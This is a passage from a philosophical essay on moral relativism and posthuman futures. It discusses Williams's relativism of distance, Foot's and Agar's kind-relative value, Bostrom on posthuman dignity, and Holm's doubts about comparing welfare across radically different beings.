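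Hurd's most damaging objection is that Williams's test stops us from judging the practices that most need it. Under the test, we shouldn't call a way of life appalling if it is so appalling that we could never adopt it. Porto Macedo's general defence of Williams is that Hurd assumes a universal, objective morality, which Williams set out to question, and so attacks a kind of relativism that he also rejected. This seems a fair reply to her worries about reality and rationality, but her objection about appalling practices doesn't depend on a universal morality. Someone who thinks her values are only her own can still ask why she should apply them to mild offenders and withhold them from the worst.

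Williams's view allows us to condemn an appalling society if we have to deal with it, and to call an ancient one unjust. Fricker finds the exception for justice arbitrary. Many other moral concepts also descend from older versions, so if this history lets us apply "unjust" to the distant past, it should let us apply "cruel" too.

### Distance, reasons and blame

Besides accepting the relativism of distance, Williams believed that inquiry couldn't settle moral disagreements as it settles scientific ones. But he admitted that this second belief doesn't imply relativism, because people can intend their values to apply to the whole world without thinking that inquiry would vindicate them.

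Williams also held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead her to it from what she already cares about. Fricker shows that he didn't take this to rule out judging people who don't share our reasons. In one of his examples, a man treats his wife badly and may care about nothing that would lead him to treat her better. In that case, Williams would deny that the man has a reason to change but would still call him heartless. So the samurai can't be exempt from judgement just because he doesn't share our reasons.

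*A Humanistic Discipline* (2020), a lecture on Williams given at King's College London, traces his main ideas, including the relativism of distance, to a single conviction, that people are free to set their own ends. He thought so because avoiding false beliefs and bad reasoning leaves it largely open what to value. This conviction may well explain why the relativism of distance attracted him, but people who are free to choose their values are presumably also free to choose ones that condemn the samurai.

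Fricker suspects that blame was Williams's real concern. She describes a schoolmaster of a few decades ago who regularly caned boys. He took no pleasure in it and sincerely believed, like most people around him, that it was good discipline. Fricker thinks he did wrong, since he was assaulting children, but that we shouldn't blame him. On her *relativism of blame*, people are not to blame for an act if their place in history or their culture left them unable to think the moral thought that would have stopped them. A schoolmaster today who couldn't see the problem, although everybody around him could, would be to blame.

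If critics had already begun to object to caning and the schoolmaster complacently ignored them, Fricker thinks we can feel *moral-epistemic disappointment*, a criticism of his lack of moral imagination that stops short of blame. She is willing to blame even someone as distant as Henry VIII for having Anne Boleyn put to death, since people in his time were able to see what was wrong with killing one's wife.

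If the backup society treats destroying a body as a minor offence and we think it a serious wrong, we don't have to regard the offender as a murderer in our sense. We can say that she did something terrible and that nobody in her position could have been expected to see that it was wrong. This keeps much of what is attractive in Williams's view and still lets us judge. People in that society might likewise be disappointed in us if we turn out to have ignored a moral objection that others were already making.

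### What Williams says about future societies

Williams also applies the relativism of distance to the future. He says that people in a future society are the only case in which we can confront other values purely notionally and still have some responsibility for them. We can't live as those people will, but we may be able to "seal our values into future generations", or we may refuse to try.

Williams thinks we should hold back from shaping the future, much as we should hold back from judging the past. To confidently make sure that later people share our values, we would need to be confident in those values and also convinced that they are objective. He approves of the confidence but thinks the conviction is misguided.

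Williams still wants us to leave future people the resources for an adequate life, what we take to be our knowledge, and the habits of reflection and free inquiry. We have reason to pass on more of our values to our children, because anyone with ethical values will want to reproduce them, but this won't determine much about what more distant generations believe. He thinks that if new developments ever gave us more influence over those generations, we would do better not to use it.

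Williams's advice need not repeat crude relativism's error of turning relativism into a rule of tolerance for everybody, because he is telling us how to act on our own values, not deriving a universal rule from the meaning of "right". But it is less clear why we need to think our values are objective before trying to pass them on. Parents can teach their children honesty without thinking its value is objective, and Williams doesn't ask them to think so. Someone who hates cruelty could likewise want less of it in a thousand years without thinking it objectively wrong.

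Another of his arguments gives a better reason for restraint. He imagines Martians who threaten to destroy the Earth unless humans agree on one form of ethical life. After a couple of generations people might agree, but their agreement would not show that this way of life was well founded, because the Martians had forced them to agree. Similarly, if we fixed our descendants' values, their approval of those values would not show that the values were well founded.

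### Does causing an outlook make the confrontation real?

The outlooks of a Bronze Age society and a distant future one may be equally impossible for us to adopt, but we can affect only the future one. On Williams's definition, causing an outlook doesn't make our confrontation with it real, because bringing about a way of life for others doesn't enable us to live it. Parents who emigrate can likewise raise a daughter in a culture that they never manage to enter themselves.

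But not all his reasons for suspending judgement apply to the future. In "Human Rights and Relativism", a paper published after his death, he says that relativism applies to the past because the past is "not within our causal reach" (quoted by Fricker). If the past were merely another country, he adds, we might have to wonder what to do about it. We do have to wonder what to do about the future. In the 1985 book, he says that what matters above all is whether there is a question to settle about how one group or another is going to live. Some present decisions may settle that question for future people, who have no say in it.

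Officials might have to choose between two policies, one that will probably lead to a society whose members think for themselves, and another that will probably lead to a society of contented servants who never question an order. The officials couldn't live in either society. If judging these societies had no point, the officials could just as well choose at random, but Williams plainly wouldn't advise that. His own advice favours the society with free inquiry, and he admits that handing on free inquiry favours some forms of life over others. Even to leave people enough for an adequate life, we need some view of what makes a life adequate.

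He could reply that he is only judging what we should do now, not how good the later societies would be. A person can refuse to burn down a library without having an opinion about its future readers. This reply works if she can leave the choice to later people, but the officials can't, since either policy shapes the people who would be choosing. Causing an outlook seems to give us a reason to judge it, even if it never becomes a real option for us. On this view, there is more point in judging the far future than the Bronze Age, whichever is more alien, because we can still affect the future.

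Distant societies may still be harder to judge well. Williams insists that we should conceive of a society concretely, as a whole, before we worry about whether to judge it. He says that many stories about the distant past are fantasies that use other societies as emblems, and remarks that such fantasies have moved from exotic peoples to extraterrestrials, who can't resist them. The inhabitants of imagined futures can't resist them either. The backup society has only the features somebody chose to give it, so when we condemn it, we are judging a description that may fit no society that ever exists.

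### Small steps to a closed outlook

A radically different future would probably arrive gradually. Biopolitical Philosophy's *Relativism of Distance*, a 2025 blog post about Williams, compares a moral outlook to the ship of Theseus, whose owners replaced it plank by plank. Societies can't keep debating everything, so they treat some questions as settled, though they can still revise the answers. Over enough time, small revisions can produce a very different set of values.

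The backup society might begin with hospitals storing backups only of dying patients. A generation later, everyone would have one, and courts would begin to give shorter sentences to killers whose victims came back. Their grandchildren would see such a killing as assault, and eventually people would see it as property damage. Each generation could adopt the next one's outlook without much self-deception, but the first generation couldn't adopt the last one's. So an outlook can be closed to us even if it is a real option for people whose own outlook is a real option for us.

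If we followed Williams's test strictly, each generation could judge the next step but nobody could judge the whole change. That would be strange, since people sometimes object to a small step because of where it may lead. Williams recognised that distance is a matter of degree, so he could say that the point of judging fades gradually along the series. But the first generation's decision may affect the outcome most, and on this view that generation would have the least reason to judge the outcome.

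Williams's definition may also allow a different answer. Whether an outlook is a real option for a group depends partly on whether the group could change its situation. The final outlook is closed to the people now alive, but it may be open to a society that lasts two hundred years as its members are replaced, since each step towards that outlook was open. Williams must have meant the people now alive, because he treats future outlooks as notional. But a country choosing a constitution or a long research programme often thinks of itself as a society that outlasts its current members.

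The final outlook isn't necessarily good just because every generation accepted the next step. A society could return to slavery by steps that each seemed reasonable to the people who took them. The blog post, drawing on another scholar's reading of Williams, suggests that we can understand past outlooks because we can imagine not knowing what we know, but can't adopt them because we can't act as though we didn't know it. The first generation would find it harder to understand later outlooks, because it would have to imagine knowing things that nobody has yet found out.

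## The view that values belong to a kind of being

A samurai and a modern office worker would disagree about a great deal, but both need sleep and company, and both needed care as children. Defenders of kind-relative value think these shared needs matter more than the differences in outlook. On their view, much of what is good for the samurai is good for him because he is human, and might be worth nothing to another kind of being.

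### Natural goodness

Aristotle held an early version of this view. The philosopher Philippa Foot revived it in *Natural Goodness* (2001), drawing on work by Michael Thompson. Foot begins with plants and animals. An oak needs deep roots to stay upright, so an oak with shallow roots has a defect, regardless of what people want to use it for. Shallow roots may be good in a cactus, so to judge a plant we need to know how plants of its kind live.

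Thompson examined sentences that describe how a kind of creature lives, such as "wolves hunt in packs". These sentences aren't statistical claims, since "the mayfly breeds shortly before it dies" is a true description of how mayflies live even though most die before they can breed. Foot adds that such a description sets a standard only if the feature it describes does something for the creature. Blue tits have a blue patch on their heads, but a blue tit without one has no defect if the patch plays no part in how blue tits survive and reproduce.

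Foot judges people in the same way. She thinks a wolf that eats with the pack but never hunts with it is defective, and that a person who breaks promises whenever it suits him is defective too, because humans depend on being able to trust one another. She thinks we find out what is good in a human by looking at what human life requires. She doesn't reduce the human good to survival and reproduction, since people can have good reasons not to have children.

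On this view, Darwin's intelligent bees might be right to kill their brothers. If the killing does for the hive what promises do for a human village, there is something wrong with a bee who refuses to take part, just as there is with a woman who kills her brother. The judge's own standards make no difference, which separates this view from framework relativism. Bees and humans who understood each other's lives should agree about both cases.

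The view is harder to apply to a new form of life. Suppose a member of the backup society hardly grieves for a friend whose backup has failed. If she is human, this is probably a defect, since people who can love usually grieve. If she belongs to a new kind, we have to know how that kind lives, and a first generation may not have a settled way of life. Foot's method leads to opposite verdicts depending on which kind we assign her to, and it provides no way to decide which kind she belongs to.

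Engineers could also design a kind. If they made a species that could flourish only by serving its owners, a member that refused an order would be defective by Foot's standards, like the shallow-rooted oak. Most people would object to making such a species, but Foot's standards apply to individuals within a kind and don't rank the kinds. John McDowell raised a related problem by imagining a wolf that acquires reason. The wolf could ask why it should keep hunting with the pack, and "wolves hunt in packs" would not answer the question. An intelligent member of the servant species could likewise ask why it should serve its owners.

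### Agar's species-relativism

In *Humanity's End* (2010), Agar set out *species-relativism*, his version of kind-relative value, in which the kinds are biological species. He allows, however, that some experiences, such as pain, may matter to many species.

He uses this view to argue against radical enhancement, which, as Blackford reports, would take people far beyond the intellect of Albert Einstein, the speed of the sprinter Usain Bolt or the 122-year lifespan of Jeanne Calment. Agar accepts moderate enhancement, such as genetic changes that would let an ordinary person compete with today's elite athletes. A review of his later book, *Truly Human Enhancement*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews mentions the ability to run a marathon in fifteen minutes, at about 170 kilometres per hour, among the things he rejects. Agar doesn't doubt that such powers would be useful, but perhaps neither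 the runner nor the crowd would get from the race what people now get from a marathon.

Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011) reconstructs his case as follows:

1. Humans should pursue what promotes or honours their values, and avoid what doesn't.
2. What members of one species properly value may lack value for members of another.
3. Radical enhancement may create beings who are not human.
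4. So it may create beings whose experiences and ways of living lack value for humans.
5. So humans should not pursue radical enhancement.

The conclusion is much firmer than the premises, which are mostly about what *may* happen. To get from one to the other, Agar uses the *precautionary principle*, on which we should avoid an action that might have a terrible outcome, even an unlikely one, unless its defenders can show that the outcome won't occur. But anyone applying the principle has to specify which outcomes are bad enough, how much evidence there must be that the action would cause them, and what we should do in response. Philosophical Disquisitions points out that Agar still has to supply these details.

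Long life is one of Agar's main examples. Suppose a climber of forty expects to live another forty years, and a weekend's climbing carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. Her expected loss is about a day and a half of life. If a treatment stops her ageing and she can expect another thousand years, her expected loss from the same weekend rises to about five weeks. Agar predicts that people who don't age will come to fear death so much that it restricts their lives. The climber might give up climbing, and later driving. Aubrey de Grey, a prominent advocate of life extension, agrees with the prediction and admits that he is already afraid of driving. Agar also worries that such a long life would weaken the climber's attachment to the people and causes she now loves, and might even make her a different person. She might be content with her safer life, but by the standards she had at forty, she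 would have lost much of what made life worth living.

The prediction is speculative, and Blackford suspects that de Grey's fear of driving is just a quirk. The numbers don't clearly support it either. Each weekend of climbing puts the same fraction of her remaining life at risk, one part in 10,000, so although she would lose more years by dying, she also has more years to risk. Ageing would eventually have stopped her climbing anyway.

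The example also doesn't depend on the climber becoming a different species. Agar counts creatures as one species if they can breed with each other and not with outsiders, and he expects radical enhancement to create barriers to reproduction. Blackford replies that these barriers would be mostly psychological and perhaps no greater than those between social classes. If the climber had children with an ordinary man, she would still be human by Agar's definition, and everything Agar fears could still happen to her. Blackford also doubts that there are many universal human values, or that remaining human is one of them, since many people resent the limits of the human body.

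What is valuable plausibly depends on the kind of being, but species is probably the wrong way to sort beings into kinds. Music may have little value for someone who has never been able to hear, though she is as human as a violinist. It seems better to ask what a particular being can experience and do, and what it needs.

### Loyalty to one's own species

In "The Human Prejudice", Williams asks whether people may give special consideration to humans simply because they are human. Critics call doing so *speciesism* and compare it with racism. In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) explains and defends Williams's answer, which begins by rejecting Sidgwick's point of view of the universe. Nothing, including humans, is important from that point of view, but "human beings matter more to us".

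The usual alternative is that being a *person* matters, which means having properties such as sentience, rationality and moral agency. Williams asks why these properties should matter. If they matter because we care about them, then humanity matters too, because we also care about it. If they matter because they are simply better than the remarkable abilities of insects, we seem to be imagining that the universe itself values them more. Some philosophers appeal instead to an impartial observer who takes on everybody's suffering. Williams thinks such an observer would find that suffering unendurable and want to annihilate the planet.

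Williams then imagines aliens, cleverer and better than we are, who conclude that the universe would be better off if they removed our prejudices, or removed us. He suspects that people who care about persons rather than humans might collaborate with the aliens, because they couldn't be sure that their reluctance wasn't another self-serving prejudice. He thinks the only question left is which side we are on. He compares resistance to the aliens with a people's defence of its culture against a stronger group, and acknowledges that such loyalty can involve lies and violence.

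Peter Singer, answering Williams in 2009, pointed out that people usually hear "Whose side are you on?" in wars and ethnic conflicts, where it makes any doubt look like treason. Julian Savulescu (2010) objected that a racist could treat "he's white" as a reason that needs no further support, just as Williams treats "it's a human being". Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes have actually worked. Racists have tended to produce bad theories about intelligence, whereas many people's concern for humanity is at least as basic as anything that could justify it. This may be true, but a basic attitude can still be a prejudice, as Williams accepted.

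Savulescu also denies that defenders of personhood must assume that anything matters from the universe's point of view. He says they can appeal to properties that people value and to the badness of suffering. Grau thinks the appeal to what people value only gives their view the same kind of basis as Williams's. If the badness of suffering is meant to give everyone a reason, whatever they care about, Williams would deny that such reasons exist, as Harman did in his example of the Martians.

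Savulescu seems right that someone could resist the aliens without loyalty to the human species. The people the aliens plan to remove want to live and haven't agreed to die, and the same objection would apply if we planned to remove the aliens. Loyalty would matter more if the aliens harmed nobody and only tried to persuade us to stop preferring humans, but it is less clear that we ought to resist them in that case.

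Loyalty can also conflict with other values. A post from the Canadian Philosophical Association imagines human descendants who torture children as an art form and compete with another species that supports what we care about most. The post argues that we should help the other species if we can, because shared values matter more than shared ancestry. But it allows for successors who have thought further than we have and whose values build on ours but differ from them.

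Even if Williams is right, posthumans would have the same reason to stand by each other as humans do. His argument doesn't imply that their lives are worth less than ours, and Grau explicitly allows that a non-human could have a moral status equal to or higher than a human's.

### Hoel and the Shakespeare test

In *How to Prevent the Coming Inhuman Future*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that keeping humanity human should be a central aim for anyone who cares about the long-term future. His first reason is that humanness has moral worth in itself, over and above happiness. His second is that as civilisations become less like present humans, our judgements about them grow less certain until they no longer apply. He says that killing one individual would be "not even a sneeze" to a planet-wide mind, and he thinks the same of killing a digital person who can copy herself without limit.

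These reasons don't fit together easily. If we can't judge inhuman futures, it is hard to see how Hoel can call them horrors. He judges what would replace us as well as what would disappear, so he can't reply that he is judging only the loss. He describes a genetically designed elite who despise everyone else, a world of intelligent machines with no consciousness, and a global mind whose absorption of its members he compares to the murder of billions. We can object to the elite's cruelty, the machines' lack of feeling and the members' loss of their separate lives using present value judgements that don't mention humanness.

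Hoel admits that "human" is a subjective word, so he proposes testing whether a future civilisation still reflects anything in Shakespeare and whether its members could still appreciate him. The backup society would pass in part. The ending of *Romeo and Juliet* would be less tragic there, because the lovers could be restored within a fortnight, but *Othello* would still make sense to anyone who could feel jealous. The test therefore measures a degree of likeness, and Hoel needs a further argument that less likeness means less value.

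He offers *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a drugged and contented population, as an example of a world that is happy but bad because its people lack human relationships. Bostrom (2005) points out in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* that the novel's characters aren't posthuman, since their rulers have deliberately stunted most of them and taught them not to want independence. On this reading, their world is bad because they have lost abilities, and someone could have far more abilities than a human without losing any of those.

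### Rewards that may be worth nothing

*Morally valuable post-human futures?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks whether posthuman lives might have no value at all, good or bad. If a posthuman is very unlike us, we can't ask her whether she is happy and trust the answer. We might instead count her as happy when she satisfies her *reward function*, the measure of success that guides her behaviour. But then a machine whose reward function counted only paperclips would be happy in a universe full of them, and few people would call that universe wonderful. The post also gives the simpler example of an electrical switch with one position labelled "pleasure" and the other "pain", and says nobody should care which way it points.

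The author concludes that other beings' experiences are valuable to the extent that they resemble human experience. The author also suggests, more tentatively, that by "conscious" people mean something like "similar to my own mind", and reluctantly accepts that this would make a stranger in Africa count as slightly less conscious than a fellow American.

The switch example does show that satisfying a reward function isn't enough for value. But the obvious thing the switch lacks is experience of any kind. A posthuman who felt delight would have experience, however strange her delight was, so the example gives no reason to discount her.

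A commenter objects by imagining a species with no sense of humour, or no love or friendship. If someone invented humour, many members of the species would probably see no value in it. Aliens with different experiences might likewise see no value in ours, and the commenter is convinced they would be mistaken. The author replies that humour happens to be valuable to humans but isn't inherently valuable. The aliens would disagree with the author's values, but nobody could show that they were objectively wrong. The commenter then asks about aliens who have never felt anything like torture and see nothing bad in the torture of humans. By the post's method, these aliens should discount human torture because it is unlike anything they feel.

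If the humourless species watched a woman laugh at a comedian for an hour, they might correctly say that such an hour would do nothing for them. They would be mistaken to say that it does nothing for her, and they could discover this by noticing how much she pays for tickets, or how she misses laughing when she is ill. Or they might accept that the hour is good for her but still say that it counts for little because her pleasure is so unlike theirs.

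### Value for a kind and likeness to us

The humourless species' remark about themselves relies only on kind-relative value. Their dismissal of the woman's pleasure relies on a *likeness view*, on which the value of a being's experiences depends on how closely they resemble the judge's own. People who say that values are human often confuse the two views, though their implications are almost opposite. If value depends on the kind of being it is for, we have to judge a posthuman's life by what it is like for her, whereas the likeness view lets us discount her life because it isn't like ours.

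Foot's naturalism supports only kind-relative value, on which a cactus is no worse for lacking the qualities of a good oak. Agar's species-relativism is also kind-relative, and it applies to posthumans as well as humans, so posthumans may rightly value what is worthless to us. Hughes and Bostrom responded to an article by Agar in separate letters (*Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report*, 2007), and Hughes quotes Agar as saying that moral status "cannot be denied to posthumans". Agar's opposition to radical enhancement needs the further premise that humans deciding whether to create posthumans may go by what is good for humans. Williams's argument could help support that premise, but it doesn't establish kind-relative value or the likeness view.

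Hoel and the forum post do express likeness views, but most of their examples concern cruelty, death or the absence of experience, which are objectionable without any appeal to likeness. Likeness does matter as evidence. As the commenter says, people can reasonably think that electrical stimulation of a rat's brain is pleasant for the rat, because it acts as if it wants more and its brain responds much as a happy human's does. We know less about what a creature feels when it is less like us. That is a reason to be uncertain about a posthuman's joy, but treating it as a reason to count the joy for less would be a bad mistake.

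An anti-realist can still consistently hold the likeness view, as the forum post does, by treating it as a report of what she cares about. But then she can't expect the view to persuade posthumans, who, using the same method, would report caring mostly about minds like their own.

### Goods we cannot yet appreciate

Bostrom thinks that some posthuman goods may already be among our values. He relies on David Lewis's theory that something is a value for you if you would *desire to desire* it when perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. An addict may desire heroin but wish that he didn't, so heroin need not be one of his values. Something can also be a value for you before you know anything about it. Vaccari's *Why Should We Become Posthuman?* describes Agar's example of a music lover who can't yet appreciate Bach's Mass in B Minor, but would enjoy it if he were acquainted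 with it. The Mass may already be among his musical values. Bostrom suggests that some posthuman experiences may be like this for all of us, although we lack the senses or intelligence to appreciate them.

Agar objects that we don't adopt dogs' tastes, even though their sense of smell is better than ours. If posthumans with very keen noses enjoyed the smell of dog excrement, that would be no reason to make our children enjoy it. In his letter in Hughes and Bostrom, Bostrom agrees that we needn't defer to just any posthuman. She may be cleverer than we are and still be corrupt, or lack any feeling for what is valuable. He claims that if we examine our own values, we will find some that only posthuman abilities could fully realise.

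Health is Bostrom's clearest example. Agar calls the elimination of horrible diseases a universal value. Bostrom asks why avoiding cancer should stop being desirable at seventy or at any other age. He says life expectancy would rise to about a thousand years if people eliminated lethal diseases and still died from other causes at present rates. Someone who wants to avoid each disease as it comes therefore already wants something that would make her posthuman. This argument doesn't depend on Lewis's theory or on any experience we can't imagine. Agar can reply that she might lose other things she values by living a thousand years, as the climber did. He and Bostrom would then disagree about how to weigh human values against each other, without either of them appealing to posthuman values.

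Lewis's theory matters more for goods we really can't imagine. It shows that there could be such goods for us but gives no reason to think any particular one exists. Vaccari complains that Bostrom asks people to treat something unknown as a reason, and quotes Agar's comparison with someone ready to buy a house "sight unseen".

The theory may also fail in the cases where Bostrom most needs it. To be perfectly acquainted with a smell that a dog enjoys, a woman might need a dog's nose and much of a dog's brain. If she then wanted to want the smell, it would be unclear whether she had discovered one of her values or become a creature with different ones. Bach's Mass is an easier case, because a listener can learn to love it while staying much the same person. Bostrom compares becoming posthuman to an infant's growing up, which is also good for someone who can't yet appreciate it. But we can judge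 how growing up tends to turn out because we have met adults, and we have no such evidence about posthumans.

### Posthuman dignity

Some opponents of enhancement say that posthumans would lack human dignity, whatever benefits they enjoyed. Leon Kass argues that turning a man into a cockroach would dehumanise him, and that trying to turn him into more than a man might too. Fukuyama thinks each human has some essential quality, which he calls "Factor X", that gives people a higher moral status than the rest of nature. He fears that giving up this idea would endanger equality.

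Bostrom distinguishes two meanings of dignity. One is moral status, especially the right to a basic level of respect. The other is excellence or worthiness, which some people have much more of than others. He argues that posthumans could have both. He replies to Kass that human nature includes a susceptibility to dementia and a capacity for genocide as well as much that is admirable, so a trait's being part of our nature is not enough reason to keep it. Fukuyama seems to assume that the total amount of moral status is fixed, and Bostrom answers that Western societies extended full status to women, non-white people and men who owned no property without taking status from anyone else. In a passage quoted in First Things' *Transhumanists and “Human Dignity”*, he says that dignity consists in what we are and could become, "not in our pedigree or our causal origin".

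This is a good answer to the view that a being's moral status depends on how much it resembles us. A posthuman who can suffer, make plans and understand an insult has a claim to respect, even if engineers made her or she has never read Shakespeare. The answer is compatible with the view that values are relative to a kind of being, since we can owe equal respect to people who need very different things.

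Basing moral status on ability doesn't guarantee that humans and posthumans would be equals. Agar worries about "post-persons", whose moral abilities might be so far above ours that we would have to give them a higher status than ours. Vaccari cites a reply by James Wilson (2007), who follows Rawls in treating personhood as a threshold. Anyone who can understand principles of justice and pursue a conception of a good life is a person, and being better at these things doesn't make her more of one. Posthumans might draw a higher threshold. Wilson's argument would give us a reason to object, but if ability confers status, he still has to explain why greater ability stops mattering at the level most humans happen to reach.

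## The view that we cannot evaluate radically different lives

Someone can agree that posthumans would deserve full respect and still have no idea whether their lives would be better than ours. Holm thinks we have almost no way to find out. Agar argues that a posthuman way of life may lack value for humans, but Holm doubts that humans can judge it at all. His argument therefore counts equally against people who condemn a posthuman future and people who look forward to one.

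### The lion and the wildebeest

Holm compares a thriving lion with a thriving wildebeest. We know roughly what each needs. A lion does well if it hunts successfully, and a wildebeest does well if it finds grass and avoids lions. But it is hard to say which has the better life. We could count years lived, hours of rest or surviving offspring, but these measures may favour different animals, and we cannot work out which one to use by studying the animals. A thriving human and a thriving posthuman might be just as hard to compare.

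Holm thinks we can't decide which of two radically different lives is better by imagining living both. Someone who tries to imagine being a lion will probably imagine being a person in a lion's body, with human tastes. People who imagine being posthuman tend to picture themselves with a better memory and more free time. That may be accurate enough for a slightly enhanced human, but it leaves out whatever would be unfamiliar about a being less like us.

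The comparison is much easier if one of the animals isn't thriving. A healthy lion is surely better off than a wildebeest slowly dying of an infected leg, and a vet could tell us so without imagining being either of them. Hoel is therefore too quick to say that applying our ethics to a planet-wide mind would be as absurd as applying it to lions. He borrows Wittgenstein's remark that we couldn't understand a lion even if it could talk. It would be silly to blame a lion for killing, but we can know that an abscess is bad for it without understanding anything it might say.

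### Buchanan on judging human nature

Buchanan (2008), in *Human nature and enhancement*, gives a reason to be more optimistic. He responds to the fear that if we changed human nature, we would lose our standard for telling what is good. Like Bostrom, he points out that human nature has both good and bad characteristics, but adds that we can tell them apart. We must therefore already have a conception of the good by which we evaluate human nature, and we could keep using it if that nature changed. For example, we think cruelty is bad even though it is part of human nature, so we can say that a posthuman society without cruelty would be better in that respect.

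Holm and Buchanan disagree about which capacities make a life good and how much weight each should have. Suppose we score a human 4 for memory and 7 for personal attachments, and a posthuman 9 and 3. If the two capacities count equally, the posthuman leads 12 to 11. If attachments count double, the human leads 18 to 15. Our sense of how much attachments matter comes from human life, where people without close friends are usually lonely. Attachments might matter less to a being who never feels lonely, but it isn't obvious how much less.

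Buchanan's argument still works when a change improves one thing and leaves everything else alone, because then no weights are needed. Such changes may be rarer than they seem. A person who remembered everything might find it harder to forgive her sister, so improving her memory could worsen something else she values.

### 135 Earths

Holm also asks how we should add up the value of lives. If there were 135 copies of the Earth instead of one, someone who simply adds up the good in each copy would say that this is 135 times better. Someone who thinks each further copy adds less than the one before might say it is 11.6 times better, which is the square root of 135. A third person might say it is no better, because the copies contain nothing new. Each answer is difficult to refute. Since many imagined futures have enormous populations, the choice of answer could affect our evaluation more than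 anything we learn about posthuman minds.

But everyone on the 135 Earths is an ordinary human, so the example doesn't depend on posthumans. We lack an agreed theory of how numbers matter, and we would lack it even if nobody ever changed human nature. The three answers also all imply that 135 Earths are no worse than one, as long as life on Earth is good on the whole. If it is bad on the whole, the person who adds will say that 135 copies are 135 times as bad. She therefore needs to know where on her scale a life stops being worth living, which most ways of measuring welfare don't specify.

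### Why welfare scales don't compare different beings

One way to measure a being's welfare is to ask which gambles it would accept. Suppose a human thinks resting quietly is as good as a gamble with a 2/3 chance of going to a concert and a 1/3 chance of being in pain. If we call pain 0 and the concert 6, then rest is 4, since 2/3 × 6 = 4. A posthuman who is equally cautious about gambles may require a 3/4 chance of the concert. If we call her pain 10 and her concert 18, then her rest is 16, since 16 is 3/4 of the way from 10 to 18.

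| | Human | Posthuman |
|---|---|---|
| In pain | 0 | 10 |
| At rest | 4 | 16 |
| At a concert | 6 | 18 |

It looks as if the posthuman is always better off. It also looks as if a single dose of painkiller should go to her, since relief from pain would raise her welfare by 6 and the human's by only 4. But we chose the 10 and the 18 arbitrarily. As with Celsius and Fahrenheit, we can multiply all her numbers by any positive amount and add or subtract any amount, and the new numbers will describe her choices just as well. If we halve them and subtract 6, we get this:

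| | Human | Posthuman |
|---|---|---|
| In pain | 0 | −1 |
| At rest | 4 | 2 |
| At a concert | 6 | 3 |

Neither of them has changed, but the posthuman is now always worse off, and the human should get the painkiller because relief raises the human's welfare by 4 and the posthuman's by only 3.

Some comparisons do survive. In both tables, relief from pain is worth three times as much to the posthuman as going on from rest to a concert (6 against 2, then 3 against 1). In general, if we replace each number u with au + b, where a is positive, a gain from x to y becomes

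(ay + b) − (ax + b) = a(y − x).

If we change the scale on which we measure a being's welfare by replacing each value w with aw + b, where a is positive, the b disappears when we subtract one value from another to find a gain. The a disappears when we divide one gain by another. Comparisons of gains within one being therefore don't depend on which of these scales we use. To compare gains between two beings, we need a unit that means the same for both, and to compare how well off they are, we also need a common zero point.

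This might mean that there is no fact about which of them is better off, or only that their choices don't reveal it. If a pain has a definite intensity, then the posthuman's pain is either worse than the human's or it isn't, whatever numbers we assign to them. Holm needs only the second, weaker claim, because we can't use a fact that nobody can discover to evaluate the future.

### How researchers compare different animals

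People who run farms and zoos already have to compare the welfare of different species. In *Welfare comparisons within and across species* (2023), the philosopher Heather Browning explains why this is hard even with good data. If one animal has twice as much of a stress hormone as another, it may be twice as distressed, or its body may produce more of the hormone for the same distress. We can't determine which from the measurements alone. Researchers can make progress by assuming that similar animals have similar experiences when they show similar signs. This assumption is reasonable for two hens, riskier for a hen and a trout, and perhaps no better than a guess for a hen and a posthuman.

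*Weighing Animal Welfare* (2024), by Bob Fischer and colleagues, compares species by estimating each one's *welfare range*, the distance between the best and worst states it can experience. This is meant to avoid a problem with scoring every being from 0 for the worst it can feel to 1 for the best, which would count the worst moment of a creature capable only of mild discomfort as much as the torture of a human. Fischer's team looks for traits that plausibly relate to how intensely an animal feels, and compares the results with the human range. The team's 2023 estimates put a chicken's welfare range at about a third of a human's, with an uncertainty range of 0.2% to 87%.

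That uncertainty is huge, and the method also relies on shared evolutionary history. Chickens and humans have a common ancestor and feel pain for similar reasons, so it makes sense to look for similar signs of it. But engineers could build a posthuman who screams without feeling anything, or suffers terribly and can't show it. Still, the work on animals shows that people can make some progress without a perfect common scale, and a posthuman descended from humans might have more in common with us than a chicken does.

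### Judgements that don't need a full ranking

Rough comparisons are sometimes enough. Suppose we know only that one unit of the posthuman's welfare is worth between 0.1 and 10 human units. This range doesn't settle the painkiller case, because her gain of 6 could be worth anything from 0.6 to 60 human units, while the human's gain is 4. But if a policy would lower her welfare by 600 units and raise the human's by 4, her loss is worth at least 60 human units, so we should reject the policy. The economist Amartya Sen developed a theory of this *partial comparability* in 1970.

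Many judgements about the future compare different ways the same being's life could go, so they don't require a common scale for her life and ours. If we could create a posthuman with or without a disease that causes her agony, and nothing else depended on the choice, we could say that she would be better off without it. Negative judgements also seem easier to make than positive ones. We can be fairly sure that a world full of suffering is bad, but much less sure which of two happy worlds is better.

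None of this refutes Holm's conclusion if it is a claim about overall rankings. Deciding whether thriving posthumans should replace thriving humans is like comparing the lion with the wildebeest. But most of the futures people argue about also involve diseases, deaths and unwanted suffering, and Holm's argument doesn't prevent us from judging those.

### Holm's dilemma about the singularity

Some transhumanists expect a *technological singularity*, a point at which machines more intelligent than people start to change the world so fast that nobody living earlier can foresee the result. Holm presents its supporters with a dilemma. If we can't foresee what follows the singularity, we can't recommend it, because we don't know that it will be good. If we can, the singularity doesn't prevent us from evaluating what follows, and its supporters should describe and defend that future like any other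 proposal.

The view that we cannot evaluate radically different lives works well against anyone who says that life after the singularity is unimaginable but also promises that it will be wonderful. Still, choosing the unknown can be sensible when the alternative is bad enough. A man trapped in a burning house should probably jump into the fog even if he can't see the ground. A supporter of the singularity could argue in the same way if she believed that humanity would otherwise die out, although she would need good evidence for that belief. Opponents face a similar problem, since they can't condemn a future that they can't imagine.

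We might also be able to predict some things about life after the singularity but not others. People today may have no idea how anybody would spend their days then, but they could still have reason to expect that nobody would die of cancer, or that most humans would die in the transition.

### Roden on making or becoming posthumans

The British philosopher David Roden argues in *Posthuman Life* (2014) that we can't work out in advance how strange posthumans might be. He thinks of them as beings that have come to live independently of human society. He says they might differ from us so much that we could assess them only by producing or becoming them.

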